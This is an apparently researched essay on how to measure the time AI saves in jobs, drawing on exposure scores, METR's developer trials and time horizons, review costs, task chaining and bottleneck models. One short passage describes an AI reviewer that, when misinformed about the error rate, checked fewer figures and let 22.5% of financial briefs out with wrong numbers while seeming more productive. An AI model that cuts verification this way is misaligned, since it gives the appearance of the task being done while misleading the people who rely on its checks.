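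The minutes are a simulated host's estimates, so they are less exact than a time study's. The estimate for updating the waiting list is "1–10 min". If the other steps take ten minutes in all, updating the list is anywhere from 9% to 50% of the task. Wan and colleagues think their lower figure is closer to what current models can do, because it comes from a detailed account of each task. They may be right about chatbots, but the figure is probably too low for the many workers who now have agents that can operate other software. The best feature of the method is that a real host could read the account and say which minutes are wrong, which nobody can do with a bare label of E1.

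### Asking workers and experts

In a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, Gmyrek and colleagues surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland about the potential for automating 2,861 tasks. They collected 52,558 ratings, or about 18 per task. A smaller group of Polish and international experts reviewed a large sample of the scores and adjusted them over several rounds of discussion. The researchers then used the results to build an AI model that predicts scores for nearly 30,000 tasks in the Polish classification of occupations and for the tasks in the international one.

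The resulting index places a quarter of the world's workers in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% in the highest exposure category. Clerical occupations score highest, as they did in the ILO's 2023 index.

These ratings are based on the judgments of people with some knowledge of the work, which is a clear advantage over asking only a language model. But respondents rated tasks from across their broad occupational group, so some must have rated tasks they never do. The survey also covered only about a tenth of the Polish tasks, and a model predicted the scores for most of them. Finally, respondents judged how far AI could automate a task, not whether it would halve the time the task takes. A forecaster cannot simply replace the E classes with these scores.

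Even people who know a task well may not know how AI would change the time it takes. The clearest evidence comes from software development.

### What timed trials have found

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) timed 16 developers on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%, both further off than the developers' own forecast.

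The developers knew roughly which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times without AI and 0.64 with AI. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times. A rater could therefore rank durations well enough to produce reasonable time shares and still get the exposure scores wrong.

Becker and colleagues also did something close to a time study, labelling screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds by activity, such as writing code, searching for information, prompting an AI system, waiting for it and reviewing its output. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching. But they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A rater who considers only how fast AI writes code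 would miss the reviewing, the waiting and the rejected suggestions.

The 19% slowdown applies to experienced developers working on large projects with the AI of early 2025, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed the data with a method better suited to so few developers and got an interval that just includes zero. He also shows that the size of the slowdown depends on the kind of average used. The typical task took 19% longer, but total hours rose by 24%, or by 34% without a correction for the AI group having drawn slightly longer tasks by chance. A forecaster who wants to know how much of a working week AI saves needs the change in total hours. We cannot tell from the data how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. The share of tasks on which it saved time could be anywhere from 3% to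 82%.

A later trial suggested the opposite. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a similar experiment using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, which are the kind where AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably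 made people more selective.

A pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem because every participant used AI. They spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The pilot does not measure how much time either model saves over working without AI. But if changing the model can nearly halve the time again, a measured saving can quickly go out of date.

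In other kinds of work, the savings vary widely. Lijo collects results from trials published between 2023 and 2026, including these:

| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A small programming task | 56% less | No clear difference |
| Writing | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consulting tasks that suit the AI | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
| A consulting task chosen because the AI did it badly | 18–30% less | Wrong answers up 14–25 percentage points |
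| Physicians reasoning about cases | 119 seconds more per case | Scores 6.5% higher |

Only the programming task passes the halving test. Most of these trials used AI systems that are now far out of date, so they are poor evidence about how many tasks would pass today. But they show that AI can be very useful for a task, such as writing, without halving the time it takes. Claude's estimate of about 80% time savings, based on its own conversations, looks high compared with these results, though it covers a different mix of work.

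### The cost of checking

The largest gap between claimed and plausible savings comes from leaving out the time spent checking the AI's work. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks, it said frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to Lijo, an expert needs 404 minutes on average for the tasks in the published part of the test, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5. But an expert needs 109 minutes to review a draft. Even if every draft were fine, the work would take 113.5 minutes, or 3.56 times as fast as the expert alone.

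If the expert has to redo the task from scratch whenever the draft is worse than the expert's own work, which happened 61% of the time, the work is only 1.12 times as fast. The saving is therefore between 11% and 72%, so we can't tell from these data whether the tasks pass the halving test. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and drafts from newer models should need redoing less often. But the upper limit hardly depends on the quality of the drafts, and it rises only if people can review them faster or safely stop reviewing them.

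Workers can always save time by checking less. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs with nine figures each. 30% of the drafts had an error. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it let no errors through. When he told it 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but the misinformed reviewer would have seemed more productive if judged only by time.

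### Timing the work with and without AI

A time study of the claims clerk could measure what exposure scores only assume. An analyst would time similar claims with and without AI, breaking the AI method into its own elements. Someone who does not know how each claim was processed would then check the results for errors. The figures here are hypothetical, and the minutes are averages per claim:

| | By hand | With AI, checked | With AI, unchecked |
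|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the AI | | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wait for it | | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Check the result | | 1.60 | 0 |
| Correct mistakes | | 0.30 | 0 |
| **Total minutes** | **4.00** | **2.40** | **0.50** |
| Time saved | | 40% | 88% |
| Claims with an error | 2% | 3% | 10% |

AI fails the halving test both with checking, because it saves too little time, and without checking, because the quality is too low. Whether the company should use AI is a separate question, which Lijo suggests answering by dividing the minutes saved per task by the increase in the error rate. This gives the **break-even cost** of an error, which is 1.60 ÷ 0.01 = 160 minutes for checked claims and 3.50 ÷ 0.08 = 44 minutes for unchecked claims. If correcting an error takes an hour, the company saves a minute per claim overall by using AI with checking and loses 1.3 minutes per claim by using it without checking.

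A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changes at the same time. For example, the clerk may have become more experienced, or the claims simpler. An employer can avoid this by choosing at random which claims the clerk processes with AI. The employer also has the advantage of being able to assign the work, whereas METR's volunteers could hold back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

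Repetitive work needs a much smaller trial than varied work. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in average time, the usual formula for the number of claims in each group is:

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (CV ÷ 0.10)²**

With a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.2, as for the simple claims, the analyst needs 63 claims with AI and 63 without. With a CV of 0.5, the analyst needs 392 of each. If AI helps some clerks more than others, the study also needs enough clerks. Lijo calculates that the first METR trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 25% or more, and would have needed about 1,350 tasks to detect one of 10%. It is therefore easiest to measure the time AI saves in jobs that have standard times.

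AI agents make tasks harder to time. Some developers in METR's later trial struggled to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose the clerk spends one minute instructing an agent, processes other claims by hand for the ten minutes it runs, and then spends two minutes checking the result. The claim takes 13 minutes from start to finish but only three minutes of the clerk's time. If the clerk would have needed four minutes by hand, AI has more than tripled the elapsed time but cut the clerk's time by a quarter. To forecast how much labour the work needs, the analyst should count the three minutes plus any time the clerk loses switching between claims.

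## Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

If longer tasks were harder for AI, forecasters could use durations to estimate which tasks AI will be able to do next. In software, duration and difficulty are strongly linked, and AI systems can now complete tasks that take people about a working week. In a much broader sample of text-based work, AI's success hardly depends on duration. Even in software, duration is a poor guide to difficulty for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes, and most standard times are 30 minutes or less.

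### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, which ran the trials with software developers, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions as the AI and work as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half.

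The AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

**log-odds of success = slope × log₁₀(human time ÷ time horizon)**

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the chance is 50%. The slope is the change in log-odds when the human time rises tenfold. Suppose a system has a time horizon of 50 minutes and a slope of −2. Its chance of success is 88% on a 5-minute task, 50% on a 50-minute task and 12% on a 500-minute task. Its 80% time horizon is 10 minutes, the task length at which its chance of success is 80%.

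The time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, a day spent on 97 simple insurance claims is a five-minute task done 97 times.

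Tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only that a task takes two hours would have had little idea which group it was in.

### From 50 minutes to a working week

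According to the original paper's abstract, leading systems such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR reported when it announced the results that how long a task takes humans strongly predicted whether an AI system would succeed at it. AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps.

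The systems soon became too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Alexander Barry calculated in a 2026 note for METR that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, would have lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

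METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with a rise from 50 minutes in the 2025 report to 40 hours 20 months later, which is a 48-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have reached only about six hours.

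The new suite also includes open-ended work that depends on judgement, where AI does less well. METR asked AI systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year ago were clearly below it.

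Training is a likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts, works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up mainly in those fields. Reinforcement learning works poorly for choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and slow to confirm. So two tasks can take a person equally long and still differ greatly in how well developers can train AI to do them. OpenAI has similarly reported that its models do worse on real work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks.

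Nobody can say with much confidence how long the trend will last. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to METR's earlier data. The models fitted that data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### A flatter curve for text-based work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern across the whole labour market. They used GPT-4 to select O\*NET tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which leaves out purely physical work. They wrote two instances of each task and gave each instance to five of more than 40 AI models. People with experience of the job estimated how long each instance would take a person and scored each response from 1 to 9. A score of 7 means a manager would accept the response as minimally sufficient without edits.

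In more than 17,000 evaluations, about 60% of the responses reached this standard, and duration made little difference. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the log-odds of success by 0.31, which is a fall of 7.6 percentage points from 60%. Stricter standards lowered success at every duration but did not make it fall more steeply with duration. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

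Mertens and colleagues liken METR's results to a crashing wave, in which AI quickly goes from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. They compare their own results to a rising tide, in which success improves gradually on tasks of every length. Gradual improvement would give workers more warning, and near-perfect performance would take longer to arrive. If progress continued at the pace of 2024 and 2025, AI would meet the standard of minimal sufficiency on most of these tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. They regard this as a particularly fast scenario.

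### How far apart the two curves are

METR has not published an estimate of the slope, but it can be calculated from the ratio of METR's 50% and 80% time horizons. In 2025, METR found that the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. The log-odds of success are 1.39 at 80% and 0 at 50%, and a factor of five is 0.70 on a log₁₀ scale, so these rounded figures give a slope of about −1.39 ÷ 0.70 = −2.0. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% horizon of 25 minutes, listed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, give a slope of −1.9.

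The curve is flatter for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Barry's note puts its 50% horizon at 12 hours and implies an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which gives a ratio of about ten and a slope of about −1.4. Much of the change comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the whole fitted curve. When Barry altered the data so that the model never failed on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the horizons became 9 hours and just over 2 hours, which gives a slope of about −2.1.

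The table shows what each slope implies for an AI system that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks:

| Human time | METR, 2025 (−2.0) | Claude Opus 4.6 (−1.4) | Mertens and colleagues (−0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 92% | 86% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 17% | 27% | 52% |

The slope also affects how much success rates improve as the time horizon grows. Mertens and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.8 months, almost the same as METR's 3.6, but each doubling reflects a much smaller improvement. On their curve, doubling the time horizon raises the chance of success on a given task from 50% to only 52%. With a slope of −2.0, it raises the chance from 50% to 65%. After a year at these rates, a task that AI now completes half the time would reach 57% on the flat curve and 88% on the steep one. Mertens and colleagues' direct estimate of the yearly gain is 8 to 11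 percentage points, slightly higher than the 7 points implied by their curve.

A time horizon is not very informative about a system whose curve is this flat. With a slope of −0.31, the 50% horizon is about 30,000 times the 80% horizon, so the same system could have a horizon of a week at 50% success and only a few seconds at 80%.

### Why the results differ

Mertens and colleagues pooled models of very different ability, which could have flattened the curve, but the slope stayed between −0.22 and −0.32 when they controlled for model and occupation.

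The choice of tasks probably matters more. METR uses tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, explains in a 2026 note for METR that benchmark designers mostly write tasks that AI cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two. By contrast, an O\*NET task may take a week simply because it involves a lot of reading and writing, and the AI may need to produce only one document.

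The two groups also judged success differently. METR used automatic tests, while Mertens and colleagues asked people whether a manager would accept the response. Someone who reads a long report quickly may miss its errors, which would make AI look too good at long tasks. Random misjudgements would also flatten the curve, but probably not enough to explain the difference. If evaluators misjudged one response in five at random, a true fall from 60% to 17% would appear as a fall from 56% to 30%.

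Automatic tests have the opposite weakness, since work can pass them without being good enough to use. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of by an algorithm. They also did worse on messier tasks, which have less structure and are more like real work. Nathan Witkin points out in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. This shows that messiness matters as well as length, though those models are now long out of date.

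Context may also explain part of the difference. The people METR times do not know the project, so their times are closer to a new freelancer's than to an experienced employee's. Mertens and colleagues asked people who knew the job. Mertens and colleagues also had to write each task as a prompt, which may have removed some of the hardest parts of the real work, such as finding out what a client wants. However, they used only instances that the evaluators considered realistic and representative.

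Errors in the stated durations would also flatten the curve, because some short tasks would be recorded as long, and some long tasks as short. Barry found that 80% of METR's estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true length. Suppose the evaluators' errors were equally large and the middle 80% of their stated durations ran from 20 minutes to 10 hours. About three-fifths of the variation in stated durations would then be error, and a true slope of −2.0 would appear as roughly −0.75. On these assumptions, such errors could explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

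The slope also varies by type of work. In about a quarter of O\*NET's job families, Mertens and colleagues found slopes between −0.25 and −0.93, which correspond to drops in the success rate of 6 to 23 percentage points from a base of 60%. In the others, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which may partly reflect small samples. Even the steepest slope is less than half as steep as METR's from 2025. Average success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. This 26-point difference is more than three times the average effect of a tenfold change in duration, so a forecaster would learn more from knowing a task's job family than its duration.

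METR also found large differences between fields. Time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but the horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. For questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to success. Kwa also mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Price should be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes, and Kwa does not know why it didn't correlate with success. So even within software, the steep curve may not always hold.

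The flat curve is the better guide for estimating AI exposure because it comes from O\*NET tasks across many occupations. The true slope is probably somewhat steeper than −0.31 because the stated durations contain errors. METR's curve is more relevant to long, self-contained software projects with a clear test of success.

### Errors in the human times

METR doesn't have measured human times for every task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that experts estimated the times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until the November update. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

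Measured times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, though averaging several attempts reduces the error. The longest measured times are likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time moves it up the ranking. Barry's rough correction for this would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but the right figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

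Failed attempts suggest a correction in the other direction. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR leaves the attempt out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections might roughly cancel, but nobody has established that they do.

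The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their doubling time.

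The trend could still be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled. The times for those tasks would then be too short, and time horizons would be growing faster than they appear to be. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

METR's logistic curve assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty changes with human time. They found a strong link across the whole task suite, but average difficulty hardly rises for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

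Equal steps on METR's chart can represent very unequal progress. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that AI capability has no measure with units of constant size, whereas temperature has degrees Celsius.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the standard curve on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from older AI systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. The flat stretch may also be specific to METR's suite. Barry notes that the suite is small enough for the results to depend heavily on which kinds of task are common at a given length.

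Most of Mertens and colleagues' tasks take between 20 minutes and 10 hours. Over most of that range, METR's tasks get harder as they get longer, so the flat stretch does not explain why the two sets of results differ.

### Why longer tasks might be harder

Longer tasks may be harder because they contain more steps that depend on one another. Suppose an AI system completes each step correctly 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task with n steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 50% for 69 and 37% for 100. Raising the success rate per step to 99.5% moves the 50% point to 138 steps, so a small gain in reliability can double the time horizon.

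This simple model implies that the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon (69 steps compared with 22), but in METR's results the ratio was about five in 2025 and about ten for Claude Opus 4.6. Some tasks have harder steps than others of the same length, which spreads failures over a wider range of durations. AI agents can also notice and correct some of their mistakes.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that their slope, too, may reflect the number of steps that depend on one another, although their data would also fit other explanations. If they are right, many long tasks in ordinary jobs contain more work but not longer chains of dependent steps. For example, summarising 20 customer complaints takes about 20 times as long as summarising one, but a mistake in one summary does not spoil the others.

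People may also be slow for reasons that don't matter to AI. In the keystroke-level example, moving the hands, pointing, clicking and typing take 3.5 of the 4.85 seconds a clerk needs to enter a payment. An AI system connected directly to the claims software would skip these steps. Reading a 200-page policy could take a clerk most of a day but an AI system only a minute or two.

Other tasks are quick for people and hard for AI. Kwa attributes AI's short time horizons for operating a computer by sight to problems such as poor perception. He also puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, far shorter than its horizon for software. AI has become better at controlling robots since then, but how long a physical task takes a person still leaves out much of what makes it hard for a machine.

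### What standard times can predict

Most standard times are for short, repeated work, such as the five-minute insurance claim. If one office task has a standard time of 5 minutes and another of 20, forecasters have almost no reason to expect AI to manage the shorter one first. Below two minutes, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in METR's data, but AI systems were already succeeding at nearly all of the shortest tasks in 2025, so there is little left to predict. Some standard times cover hours of physical work, for example in shipyards, but neither METR's curve nor Mertens and colleagues' applies to physical work.

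Small differences between standard times are even less useful. A claim with three invoice lines has a normal time of 4.40 minutes, and one with ten lines takes 6.71. If AI handled 60% of the shorter claims correctly, a slope of −2.0 would predict 51% for the longer ones and a slope of −0.31 would predict 59%. The extra 2.31 minutes are all spent entering more lines, which may be the easiest part of the claim for AI.

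Standard times also assume a worker who is trained in the method and works at a normal pace, whereas the people METR times are new to the project and work as fast as they can. A skilled administrator who had never used the insurer's software might need 30 minutes for a claim that the clerk processes in five, which would make it a 30-minute task on METR's scale. To compare standard times with time horizons, a forecaster would have to time newcomers doing the same work.

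The two curves also give very different predictions for tasks that take people 4.40 minutes. An AI system with a time horizon of 40 hours and a slope of −1.4 would succeed at 98% of them. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the leading models of late 2025 succeeded at 70% of one-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of only about 77% at 4.40 minutes. After another year of progress at the rate they found, that figure would still be below 90%.

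An insurer might need AI to get 99% of claims right, and neither curve can show whether it would. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Testing AI on only one kind of claim is easier, because the insurer probably has thousands of closed claims on file. If the AI system made no errors on 300 of them chosen at random, the insurer could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar claims was below about 1%.

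## What is lost when a job is timed in separate pieces

Standard times and exposure scores both add up the pieces of a job, and each piece counts the same whatever comes before or after it. While the job is unchanged, anyone can check the total by timing the whole job. Once AI takes over some of the pieces, the time that remains also depends on which activities used to overlap, how often work passes between the person and the AI, and how much of the day went to unlisted work.

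### Overlapping work

New England Telephone considered buying new workstations for its operators, the people who answered when a caller dialled 0. Its parent company, NYNEX, estimated that cutting one second from the average call would save $3 million a year. Most types of call needed fewer keystrokes on the new workstations, with each keystroke taking about 0.28 seconds, and a full screen appeared 0.88 seconds faster. Subtracting these reductions from the length of each call gave a forecast that calls would be 4.1 seconds, or 18.6%, shorter.

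*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) compared this forecast with a four-month trial on real calls, in which 24 operators used the new workstations and 24 matched operators kept the old ones. After the first month, when the operators had learned the new keyboard, calls took 0.65 seconds (3.4%) longer on the new workstations. The difference would have cost almost $2 million a year, and NYNEX decided not to buy the new workstations.

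Gray and colleagues had also built a model of the calls, without using the trial data or watching anyone use the new workstation. It predicted that calls would take 0.63 seconds longer. The model belongs to the same family as the keystroke-level model, but it allows operations to overlap, because an operator can listen, read the screen and move a hand at the same time. Some operations still have to wait for others. For example, the operator cannot greet a caller before seeing which greeting to use. A call lasts as long as its **critical path**, the longest sequence of operations that must each wait for the one before, so speeding up an operation outside that path does not shorten the call.

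In one sample call, the separate activities added up to 17.85 seconds, but the call took only 13 because some of them overlapped. The simple forecast went wrong because it ignored this overlap. For one type of call, the new workstation removed two keystrokes from the beginning, but this saved no time because the operator had been making them while talking to the customer. It also added one keystroke at the end, which lengthened the call because the operator had nothing else to do then. The faster screen didn't help much either, because an operator needs only the first line to choose a greeting, and that line appeared 0.57 seconds later than before.

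The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconstruct. No type of call lost more than four keystrokes, and four keystrokes plus one faster screen would save only 2.0 seconds. When every type of call was counted equally, the same method gave a more plausible saving of 5.2%, but this was still in the wrong direction.

The model was less precise than its overall prediction suggests. Gray and colleagues based it on one scripted call for each of 15 types, and its predicted times were off by more than 20% for eight of them. Many of these errors cancelled out in the average. The model also underestimated call times on both workstations by about 4%, which hardly affected the difference between them. But it correctly predicted which workstation would be faster for 12 of the 15 types, and it explained the difference in speed.

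Timing the pieces separately can also miss savings that come from overlap. Gray and colleagues considered playing a recording of the operator's greeting. The recording would last as long as the spoken greeting, so comparing the two times would show no benefit. But it could start before the operator had read the screen, which would shorten the call by about 0.39 seconds.

The same problem would affect an exposure score. Suppose a customer spends three minutes describing a burst pipe, and the claims clerk types for two of those minutes. Timed separately, listening and typing add up to five minutes, and typing makes up 40% of the total. An AI system that transcribes the call would take over all the typing without shortening the call.

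### Checking and handing over

Even when tasks do not overlap, their order affects how much time AI saves. Suppose a job consists of six tasks that take 10 minutes each, and AI can do three of them in one minute each. For each block of consecutive tasks given to the AI, the worker spends two minutes handing over the work and three minutes checking the result.

| | AI's tasks scattered | AI's tasks adjacent |
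|---|---|---|
| Three tasks by hand | 30 min | 30 min |
| Three tasks by AI | 3 min | 3 min |
| Checking | 9 min | 3 min |
| Handing over | 6 min | 2 min |
| **Whole job** | **48 min** | **38 min** |
| Time saved | 20% | 37% |

Half of the original hour is exposed in both cases. A forecaster who timed only the tasks would expect the job to take 33 minutes.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build a theory of automation around this effect. They treat production as a sequence of steps and call a run of consecutive AI steps a chain. A person checks only the output of the last step, so adding a step to a chain doesn't add a check. In their example, a data scientist has AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then checks only the report.

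Automating a task can therefore save more time than the task takes. Suppose AI does the first, third and fifth tasks in the scattered job, and then becomes able to do the second as well. The first three tasks now form one block, which removes one check and one handover as well as the 10 minutes the second task took. The job falls from 48 minutes to 34, a saving of 14 minutes.

It can even make sense to give AI a task that a person does faster. Suppose a task between two AI tasks takes the worker four minutes and the AI five. If the worker does it, the three tasks take 16 minutes, including two checks and two handovers. If the AI does it, they take 12. A rater scoring the middle task alone would give it an exposure score of 0, yet the company would save four minutes by automating it.

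Longer chains also have more chances to fail. If the worker has to repeat the whole block whenever the AI makes a mistake, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then:

**expected time for a block = time for one attempt ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)**

Each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right. One attempt at the block of three takes eight minutes. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, the expected time is 8 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 11 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for three separate blocks. At 60%, the expected time is about 37 minutes, which is longer than doing the three tasks by hand.

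The 38-minute estimate for the job with adjacent tasks is based on one check being enough. If the worker has to check each of the three results, the job takes 44 minutes and loses most of its advantage over the scattered job. One check might miss a mistake, since a report based on the wrong data can look sound, and a claims clerk who sees only the final payment may not notice that the AI misread the policy. A company could test how well one check works by giving workers chains of AI-completed tasks, of different lengths and with known mistakes in them, and recording how long the workers take to check them and which mistakes they miss.

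### Evidence for chains

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed the order in which people do their tasks. O\*NET does not record this, so they asked GPT-5-mini to order each occupation's tasks. They then used records of Claude conversations to label which tasks people do with AI.

Tasks done with AI tend to come one after another. Runs of these tasks average 1.45 tasks long, noticeably longer than in 1,000 versions of the data with the tasks in random order. A task is also more likely to be done with AI in occupations where the tasks next to it are too.

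But GPT-5-mini may have listed similar tasks next to each other. If it lists three writing tasks in a row and people use Claude for all three, the data will show a run of AI tasks even if nobody passes work from one to the next. Comparing the data with random orders cannot rule this out. The labels also don't show whether anyone gave AI several tasks at once. Demirer and colleagues got similar results with ten other prompts, but a language model could group similar tasks whatever the prompt.

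They also tested whether scattered exposure reduces the use of AI. Sales engineers, history teachers and first-line supervisors of firefighters each have 25 tasks, 32% of them exposed, but people use AI for different shares of these tasks. The share is larger where the exposed tasks are closer together. Across 872 occupations, the results depend on which tasks count as possible links in a chain. Scattering has no statistically significant effect if only tasks that need no further software (E1) count, but more scattering is associated with less use of AI if tasks that do need it (E2) also count.

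The second result is weaker than it looks because the regression adjusts for an occupation's share of E1 tasks but not its share of E2 tasks. An occupation with more E2 tasks will usually have more possible chains, wherever those tasks fall in the sequence. The measure of scattering may therefore partly reflect how many tasks are exposed. The arithmetic of checks and handovers is sound, but these data do not show how much it matters in real jobs.

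### Bottlenecks

Adding up time savings also assumes that a bad result in one task leaves the value of the others unchanged. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, drop this assumption. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

**output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ**

If one task has a quality of zero, the whole job is worth nothing. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. When a company automates k tasks, the machine does each at a fixed quality θ, and the worker divides the same h hours among the rest:

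**output = θᵏ × (a × h ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

Automation therefore changes the quality of the automated tasks and gives the worker more time for the others. The table applies the formula to a job of six 10-minute tasks, with the worker's original quality and output both set to 1.

| Tasks automated | Minutes for each remaining task | Output if machine quality is 1 | Output if machine quality is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
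| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
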